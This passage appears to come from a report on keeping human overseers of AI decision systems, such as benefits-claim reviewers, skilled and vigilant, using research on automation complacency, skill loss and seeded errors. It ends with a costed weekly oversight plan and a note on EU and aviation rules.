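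This fits the idea that help is harmless if people have already done the thinking. But the experimenters randomised only the price, so people who think before asking may also learn quickly. The difference between the two predictors is also uncertain. The estimated effect of solo share was 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. The interval for requests, from −0.122 to 0.124, includes a harm almost as large as the estimated benefit of working alone.

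The loss was also in speed. In the last phase, all the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but people who had been able to buy help cheaply took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had AI and 87 for those who had paid the higher price. During a short outage, slow checking by an overseer is a much smaller problem than wrong judgments about the claims.

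#### When nothing is lost

AI help doesn't always leave people worse off. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a series of decisions in a changing situation. The help improved their decisions while it lasted, but afterwards the experimenters detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

The same paper describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people discussed claims with an AI and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy on the new claims fell from week to week. However, the study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could have caused the decline.

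These mixed results make sense if the damage depends on what the AI replaces. Someone who would have learned little from doing a task alone loses little learning by using AI for it.

### Feedback on some attempts and not others

None of the experiments so far tested whether irregular help builds more skill than constant help given the same amount of practice. Research on how people learn movements comes closest, because it compares learners who get feedback on every attempt with those who get it on only some.

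The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter put forward in 1984, holds that feedback steers learners towards the right movement, but that learners who get it after every attempt come to rely on it and pay less attention to what the movement feels like. When the feedback ends, they have no good way of telling whether they are right. The hypothesis also implies that learners who hear about every small error will keep making corrections they don't need, and so never settle on a consistent movement.

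In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990), Winstein and Schmidt tested how the frequency of feedback affects learning. People practised moving a lever in a set pattern. In one experiment, some received feedback on their error after every attempt, while others received it after half of their attempts, often at first and less often later. The two groups did about equally well during practice. On a later test without feedback, the group that had received less feedback was more accurate.

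This result has a fairly superficial resemblance to the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in that the people on a partial schedule did better once the feedback ended. Extinction experiments measure how long a response continues, while Winstein and Schmidt measured how accurate it was. Feedback about an error also provides information, and it may not be rewarding at all.

Their result has not held up well. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) pooled the experiments on reduced feedback and could not establish a reliable benefit. Many of the experiments were small, so a modest effect could still exist, though a large one would probably have shown up.

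Even a solid effect would apply only loosely to AI help, because a learner who gets feedback has already made the attempt, whereas an AI answer usually replaces the attempt. Giving feedback on half the trials instead of all of them doesn't change how much the learner practices, but giving AI help on half the claims instead of all of them takes an overseer from no unaided claims to a hundred a day. If the overseer's skill improved, that extra practice would be enough to explain it.

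### A model of delegation and skill

People also choose how much to delegate, and that choice depends on their skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how skill and delegation affect each other. In the model, people learn from the tasks they do alone, lose skill on the tasks they hand over, and hand over more whenever the AI does better than they do.

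Let *S* be the person's skill and *A* the AI's skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *D* be the share of tasks that the person delegates. The constant *f* sets how fast skill fades with disuse, and *k* sets how fast people change their habits. With these letters, the two equations are

d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S*)[(1 − *D*)(1 − *S*) − *fDS*]

d*D*/d*t* = *kD*(1 − *D*)[(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, the left-hand term represents learning, which is faster when the person does more work alone and has more left to learn. The right-hand term represents forgetting. The second bracket compares the person's losses from mistakes with the AI's. When the AI's losses are smaller, the bracket is positive and delegation grows.

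Suppose *A* is 0.5, *f* is 2, and an overseer is exactly as good as the AI. If they delegate 40 percent of their claims, learning adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to their skill and forgetting subtracts 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Their skill falls below the AI's, so they delegate more, until they delegate everything and are only as skilled as someone who never practises. If they start by delegating 20 percent instead, learning adds 0.4 and forgetting subtracts only 0.2. They overtake the AI, delegate less and less, and end up highly skilled.

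For a person who is exactly as good as the AI, the dividing line is at

*D* = (1 − *A*)/(1 − *A* + *fA*)

People who are as skilled as the AI and start above the delegation threshold end in lasting dependence. The threshold has no such simple formula for people with more or less skill than the AI, but it never falls as skill rises. Beginners can therefore become dependent after delegating quite little, though even a highly skilled person can become dependent by delegating enough.

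A better AI lowers the line. The table shows where it lies when *f* is 2.

| Skill of the AI, and of the person | Share of tasks above which dependence follows |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

Someone who starts out worse than the AI and delegates to it will often do better at first than they would have alone, but in the model they always do worse in the end. This follows partly from the generous assumption that anyone who works alone for long enough becomes perfect. If the AI's skill is 0.99, a dependent person's results will still be nearly perfect while the AI is running. The serious harm comes when the AI stops and the person has to take over.

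If someone else fixes the share of delegated tasks, the loop is broken and there is only one possible outcome. Skill then settles at

*S* = (1 − *D*)/(1 − *D* + *fD*)

When *f* is 2, this value is 0.82 for someone who delegates a tenth of their tasks and 0.33 for someone who delegates half. Skill falls as people delegate more, but it doesn't collapse past a particular point.

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to data from real people, so the percentages are illustrations. In one of several variations they tried, people learn something from studying the AI's answers, and the dependent state still exists but leaves them with some skill. In another, people overestimate the AI, and more of them end up dependent. This second variation probably applies to overseers, since one who misses most of the AI's errors will overestimate it.

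Huang and Vishnoi's model averages over many tasks at a time, so it can't show whether the schedule of help matters. In the model, an AI that is down every morning has the same effect as one that fails at random, if the person does the same share of work alone. Huang and Vishnoi also assume that practice drives skill, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

### Unaided practice or the schedule of help

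The schedule of help and the amount of unaided practice usually change together, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where only one changed.

In Bastani's experiment, both groups of AI users had help available throughout practice, but one group learned much less than the other. The clearest difference between the two versions of the AI was how much of the thinking each left to the student. The versions may also have differed in accuracy, which could account for some of the gap. In the logic puzzles, the AI was always right, and the people who worked longest before asking for help learned the most. When the feedback experiments held practice constant and varied the schedule, there was little or no difference in skill.

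On this evidence, the amount of unaided practice predicts competence better than the schedule of help. An AI that is sometimes unavailable may preserve skill, probably because people then do some of the work themselves. An AI that is unavailable at fixed times should therefore preserve it about as well. The main exception is the Polish colonoscopy study, where detection fell even though the doctors still did many unaided examinations. If the fall was real, it looks more like a drop in effort than a loss of ability.

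"Unaided practice" may also be too narrow a term. The programmers who did best on the quiz had not written the code themselves, and the pilots who paid attention to the automation kept more of their cognitive skills. Both findings are correlations in small groups, but they suggest that skill depends on the reasoning a person does, whether or not a machine is involved.

A direct test would give two groups of overseers the same 100 unaided claims a day. The AI would be off every morning for one group and for a random half of the claims for the other. If only unaided practice matters, the two groups should decide equally well after six months. If the schedule matters too, the second group should do better, because they could never count on help with the next claim.

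The kind of claim that overseers decide alone matters as well as the number. If the AI fails only on easy claims, an overseer could work alone for hours every day and still lose the ability to judge a disputed medical history. The pilots in Casner's study could still fly by hand but had trouble noticing that an instrument had failed.

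## Arranging oversight work so that skill and checking last

An overseer needs practice without AI help to keep their skill, and an occasional error to find to keep checking. A very good AI system takes away both, so an employer has to provide them deliberately. Most of the methods researchers have tried restore one and do little for the other.

### Periods without AI

The employer can switch the AI off for part of the week and have overseers decide claims themselves. This should protect skill, since skill seems to depend mostly on how much people practise, but the most direct experiments are about checking rather than skill.

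Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used much the same flight simulation as the 1993 study of complacency. An automated routine looked after the engine gauges over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then handed them back. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the routine's failures took this turn. A third group left the gauges to the automation throughout.

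All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then used manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more afterwards. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the improvement would have lasted until the next day.

Someone who watches the gauges by hand has to deal with every malfunction, not only the few that the automation misses, so people would have found malfunctions often during the ten minutes. If finding a malfunction rewards looking, this should strengthen the habit of looking. The ten minutes may also just have reminded people what a malfunction looks like.

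Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured how long people looked at an automated task over 90 minutes. When the automation was perfectly reliable, people looked at it less and less. Planned periods of manual control made this decline much smaller. The result is useful because good AI systems are closer to perfect automation than to the routines that failed often in the older experiments.

Taking a task back after a short break doesn't seem to cause problems. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, moved flight tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no loss of performance when people took over again, though ten minutes is too short a time to forget much.

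Switching much more often may be a nuisance. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) had six pilots alternate with a computer on a tracking task, switching every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They concluded that very short cycles are disruptive, although the pilots tracked more accurately with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones. An office would more likely alternate by whole mornings, which none of these experimenters tried.

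The main drawback is that working out a claim takes longer than checking one. The arrangement fails if overseers save the difficult claims for when the AI comes back. An employer can prevent that by assigning particular claims, including some hard ones, to the unaided period.

Lack of effort is harder to prevent. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell even though the doctors still worked without AI every week. The employer should therefore have someone review a sample of the unaided decisions instead of only counting them.

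### Training on failures

Overseers can also meet the AI's errors in training, where the errors can't hurt anyone. This is aimed at checking.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

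In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent.

The first group therefore learned about as much from a single real miss as the second had learned from training, but in training the first failure does no harm. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap as wide as the first is unlikely to be due to chance.

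The students learned a narrow lesson. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of them followed it, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had instead shown students wrong diagnoses in training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked around no more than other students when there was no alarm.

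An overseer who has practised catching dates that the AI has misread may be no better at noticing that it has ignored a medical report. Training needs to include an example of each main kind of error the AI makes, and new examples whenever an update to the AI changes those errors.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how long the effect lasts. The aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all the students a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed this diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer, two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early error looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others.

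Students did not differ significantly in how well they did after five correct diagnoses and after 20. If correct diagnoses gradually extinguish checking, they should have done worse after 20. But 20 may be too few to show what happens to someone who will see 200 decisions a day.

Five of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. Failure training can make people look, but an overseer who doesn't know how to judge a claim will need to practice doing so.

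This kind of training takes only a few hours and a collection of past errors. Nobody in these experiments was tested again a month later, so an employer who schedules refresher courses has to guess how often people need them.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the employer places among real outputs to test and reward checking. Airports already do something similar on a large scale. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of the bag X-rays a screener views, and the screener gets feedback on whether they caught it.

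Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of projected threat images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must stop screening until they have retrained and passed a test.

#### Why rare errors are a problem

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they do on long watches. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent in a laboratory task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer sooner that no target is there. They also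 raise fewer false alarms.

Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as particularly stubborn.

Adding targets is therefore sensible, but it doesn't always work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that improved detection interrupted long stretches of rare targets with bursts of frequent ones, and gave people feedback during the bursts. It also led to more false alarms. The bursts are a lot like ten minutes of manual control, which also gives people a spell of frequent finds.

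In the breast screening study, inserting catch trials, which are similar to seeded errors, did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. An employer who can afford a second overseer may therefore gain as much by adding one. But two overseers who rarely find anything may both stop looking, and the employer would have trouble noticing without seeded errors.

#### When people can spot the fakes

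Finding a seeded error rewards whatever the overseer did to find it. If the seeded errors look artificial, the overseer may learn to look for signs that an error was planted instead of checking whether the work is right.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the altered X-rays looked. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw, such as a knife that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags. The researchers conclude that the method still serves its purpose, but they did not test whether it helps screeners catch real weapons.

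A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If someone asks a language model to write 20 faulty decisions, they may all be faulty in the same way. Using errors the AI has actually made, with the names and dates changed, would be safer. The set would also have to include subtle errors, since a high score on obvious planted errors is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch the ones that matter.

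The software must withdraw each seed as soon as the overseer has dealt with it, whether or not they caught it. Otherwise a missed seed could lead to a real refusal letter being sent.

### Who decides when the AI helps

During unaided periods, overseers work without the AI. Another option is to keep the AI available but change who decides when it gives an answer. This is meant to support unaided work and skill.

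Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested the effect of on-demand AI help on more than 200 chess students over 12 weeks. All the students trained with an AI tutor that offered tips at key moments. Some, chosen at random, could also press a button for more help whenever they wanted it. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the students with the button improved by 30 percent and those without it by 64 percent. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a difference remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks later.

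Students asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last, although they told the researchers they knew it was bad for their chess. Skilled players overused the help button too. Highly motivated players also lost something, though less than others.

Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement rose in proportion to games played, that alone would have cut a gain of 64 percent to about 49 percent. The other 19 points of the shortfall would come from how they played. Many said pressing the button made training feel less rewarding. This suggests that easy help can weaken the reward for unaided work as well as compete with it.

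The damage came from help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Help with very easy or nearly impossible positions made little difference. The students chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the main one. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the automatic tips helped.

For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be software that withholds the AI's answer on moderately hard claims until the overseer has recorded their own decision. Hamsa Bastani suggests milder limits, such as a 30-second wait or a maximum number of requests, but the experiment didn't test these.

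#### Telling people how they use the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 British adults do ten fraction problems and then six more without help. Most participants could use an AI assistant on the first ten and were free to ask it for anything. After each problem, one group saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what that meant for their practice. A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out, with or without general guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group got both the messages and the points scheme.

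People who saw the messages asked for complete answers on about 12 percent of problems, compared with 16 percent for other AI users. On the test, they got about 66 percent right, compared with 60 percent. The evidence is weak, because Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they expected, and neither difference would quite be significant in the usual two-sided test. People who had never had the assistant got 65 percent right, so the messages at best undid some harm from using it.

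The points scheme made people use the assistant less overall, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value and may have been a weak reinforcer.

Access to the assistant did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment, unlike in Liu and colleagues' work. This may be partly because the assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40 percent of the participants who had only the assistant ever did. Making hints the default costs an employer almost nothing, so it is worth trying even on weak evidence.

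#### Helping less where people can learn most

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving aid that shares control of a simulated car and is meant to let the driver learn. For each situation on the road, it estimates how much better a learner does with help than without. The difference is small where driving is easy and where it is so hard that help achieves little. The aid guides learners towards situations where the difference is large, then helps them less.

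If *h* is the computer's normal share of control and *z* is the estimated room for learning, from 0 to 1, the computer's actual share is

*h* × (1 − *z*)

When *h* is 0.8, the computer has 72 percent of the control on an easy straight (*z* = 0.1) but 20 percent on a tight bend (*z* = 0.75).

Sixty people practised either racing or parallel parking. For each task, ten used this aid, ten used ordinary shared control and ten practised alone. After two practice laps, racing drivers who had used the aid improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. Drivers who had practised alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. In parking, the aid did clearly better than ordinary shared control mainly when the car started from an unfamiliar angle. Because the groups were tiny and the experiment took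 only an hour, the ratios suggest which method worked better but don't reliably show by how much.

Overseers would probably learn most from claims they would sometimes get wrong alone. If they decide first and see the AI's answer afterwards, they get the practice and the claimant still benefits from the AI.

#### Thinning the help gradually

An employer could also reduce AI help gradually, as experimenters thin out an animal's rewards. An overseer who suddenly goes from full help to none might give up on problems they could have learned to handle.

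None of these AI experiments tested gradual thinning. The driving aid gave less help in some places than in others, but Srivastava and colleagues kept its estimates fixed throughout the hour, so the help did not fade as people improved. In the research on movement learning, one group received feedback less often over time, but later work has not established a reliable benefit from reducing feedback.

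A fair test would have to give every group the same total amount of unaided work. For ten weeks, one group of overseers could decide ten claims alone each week. Another could start with one and add two each week until they reached 19. Both groups would decide 100 claims alone. If the second group then did better in a month without AI, the difference could be attributed to gradual thinning.

### A weekly plan

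Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 AI decisions a week. At the earlier error rate of 0.5 percent and catch rate of 80 percent, they find four of the five errors, or one error for every 250 checks.

The employer now adds 20 seeded errors, so the overseer checks 1,020 decisions containing 25 errors. At the same catch rate, the overseer finds 20 of them, or one for every 51 checks. That is about four a day instead of less than one.

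Even with twenty seeds a week, only about 2.5 percent of decisions are wrong, and people in laboratory studies miss many targets at that rate. Raising the share to 10 percent would take about 106 seeds a week, and even then untrained searchers can miss 40 percent of targets. Twenty seeds may keep an overseer in the habit of checking, but they are unlikely to overcome the tendency to miss rare targets.

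One way to get more out of seeded errors would be to copy Wolfe's bursts. The overseer could start two mornings a week with a set of 20 claims, half of them seeded errors, and get immediate feedback. The risk is that the overseer would raise more false alarms. Questioning 2 percent of the AI's correct decisions instead of 1 percent would mean rechecking about ten more claims each week, which would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

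#### What the seeds can measure

Seeds also let the employer estimate how well the overseer checks. But if the overseer catches 16 of 20 seeds in a week, the 95 percent interval for their true catch rate runs from about 58 to 92 percent. That score could come from an overseer who is slipping badly or one who is doing excellent work.

After four weeks, with 64 of 80 caught, the interval narrows to about 70 to 87 percent. The employer would need about four weeks of seeds before a change and four weeks after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 percent. Detecting a fall to 70 percent would take more than 14 weeks on each side. It would therefore be unfair to discipline someone over one bad week, and the seeds are better for checking whether a whole team is slipping.

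#### Hours and cost

Suppose that checking a decision takes two minutes and deciding a claim alone takes ten.

| Task | Number a week | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the AI's decisions | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Checking seeded errors | 20 | 40 minutes |
| Deciding claims without AI | 18 | 3 hours |

The total is 37 hours. Without the plan, the AI would have decided the 18 unaided claims and the overseer would have spent 36 minutes checking them, so unaided work adds a net two hours and 24 minutes. Preparing 20 seeds at ten minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, but ten overseers can share a set, which reduces the time to 20 minutes per overseer.

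The plan therefore takes about three hours and 24 minutes per overseer per week, which costs £85 at £25 an hour. If the overseer would otherwise have declined to catching 40 percent of the AI's errors, the plan prevents two wrong decisions a week, at about £43 each. That would be a low price if each wrong decision left a family without income, but the size of the benefit is a guess until someone tries the plan.

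Eighteen claims a week may not be enough to keep the skill, since no experiment has established a minimum. An employer could start with that number and test overseers every few months on claims they decide alone. Anyone whose results fall could get more unaided work, much as in the 1996 experiment, where some people took over only if they had been missing failures.

New overseers could begin with more seeded errors. They would find an error about once every 13 checks with 100 seeded errors a week, once every 24 with 50, and once every 51 with 20. This would give people who have only seen the AI at its best some experience of its mistakes.

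### Making the AI worse in secret

Planting seeds is more trouble for an employer than quietly using a weaker AI, but it lets fewer real errors through. If the weaker AI were wrong 2.5 percent of the time, the overseer would face the same number of errors, 25 in 1,000 decisions, and would find 20 and miss five real ones. Under the plan with seeds, the overseer misses one real error and four seeds, and the software withdraws the seeds. The weaker AI would therefore add four wrong decisions a week, or about 200 a year for each overseer.

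The employer also wouldn't know which of the weaker AI's decisions were wrong, so it couldn't tell overseers which errors they had missed or work out a catch rate, which are two of the main reasons for using seeds. Overseers would be slower to recognise a real breakdown, too.

Overseers who discovered that their employer had secretly sabotaged the AI might reasonably wonder what else they didn't know about it. They would also have signed off on decisions based on false information about the AI's reliability.

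### What to tell overseers

Overseers should know that some of the errors are seeds, roughly how many there are, and what the employer does with the scores. They shouldn't know which decisions contain seeds until they have finished checking. An overseer who found 20 errors a week without knowing about the seeds would think the AI made about five times as many errors as it does.

Employers should also tell overseers the AI's real error rate, the kinds of mistake it makes, and when an update may have changed either. Overseers can't learn this from seeded errors, because the employer chooses how many there are and what they look like. An overseer who knows that the AI often misreads one form can spend more time checking it.

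Overseers need to know in advance when the AI will be off and which claims they are responsible for during that time. Surprise outages might be a good test of how they would respond in an emergency, but they are a poor way to manage routine work, and practice seems to matter more than surprise.

Telling people to be careful isn't enough, as the first missed alarm in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues showed.

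The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. It doesn't require seeded errors, a minimum catch rate or any hours of unaided work. The requirements for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

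An employer could therefore meet the awareness requirement with a warning like the one Bahner's students received. A separate article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, which is a stronger reason to test whether those overseers can still decide claims alone.

Aviation authorities have been more specific about practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and in 2022 it published further guidance on manual flying. Both documents are advisory and let airlines decide how much hand-flying is enough, whereas the retraining rule for airport screeners is firmer.
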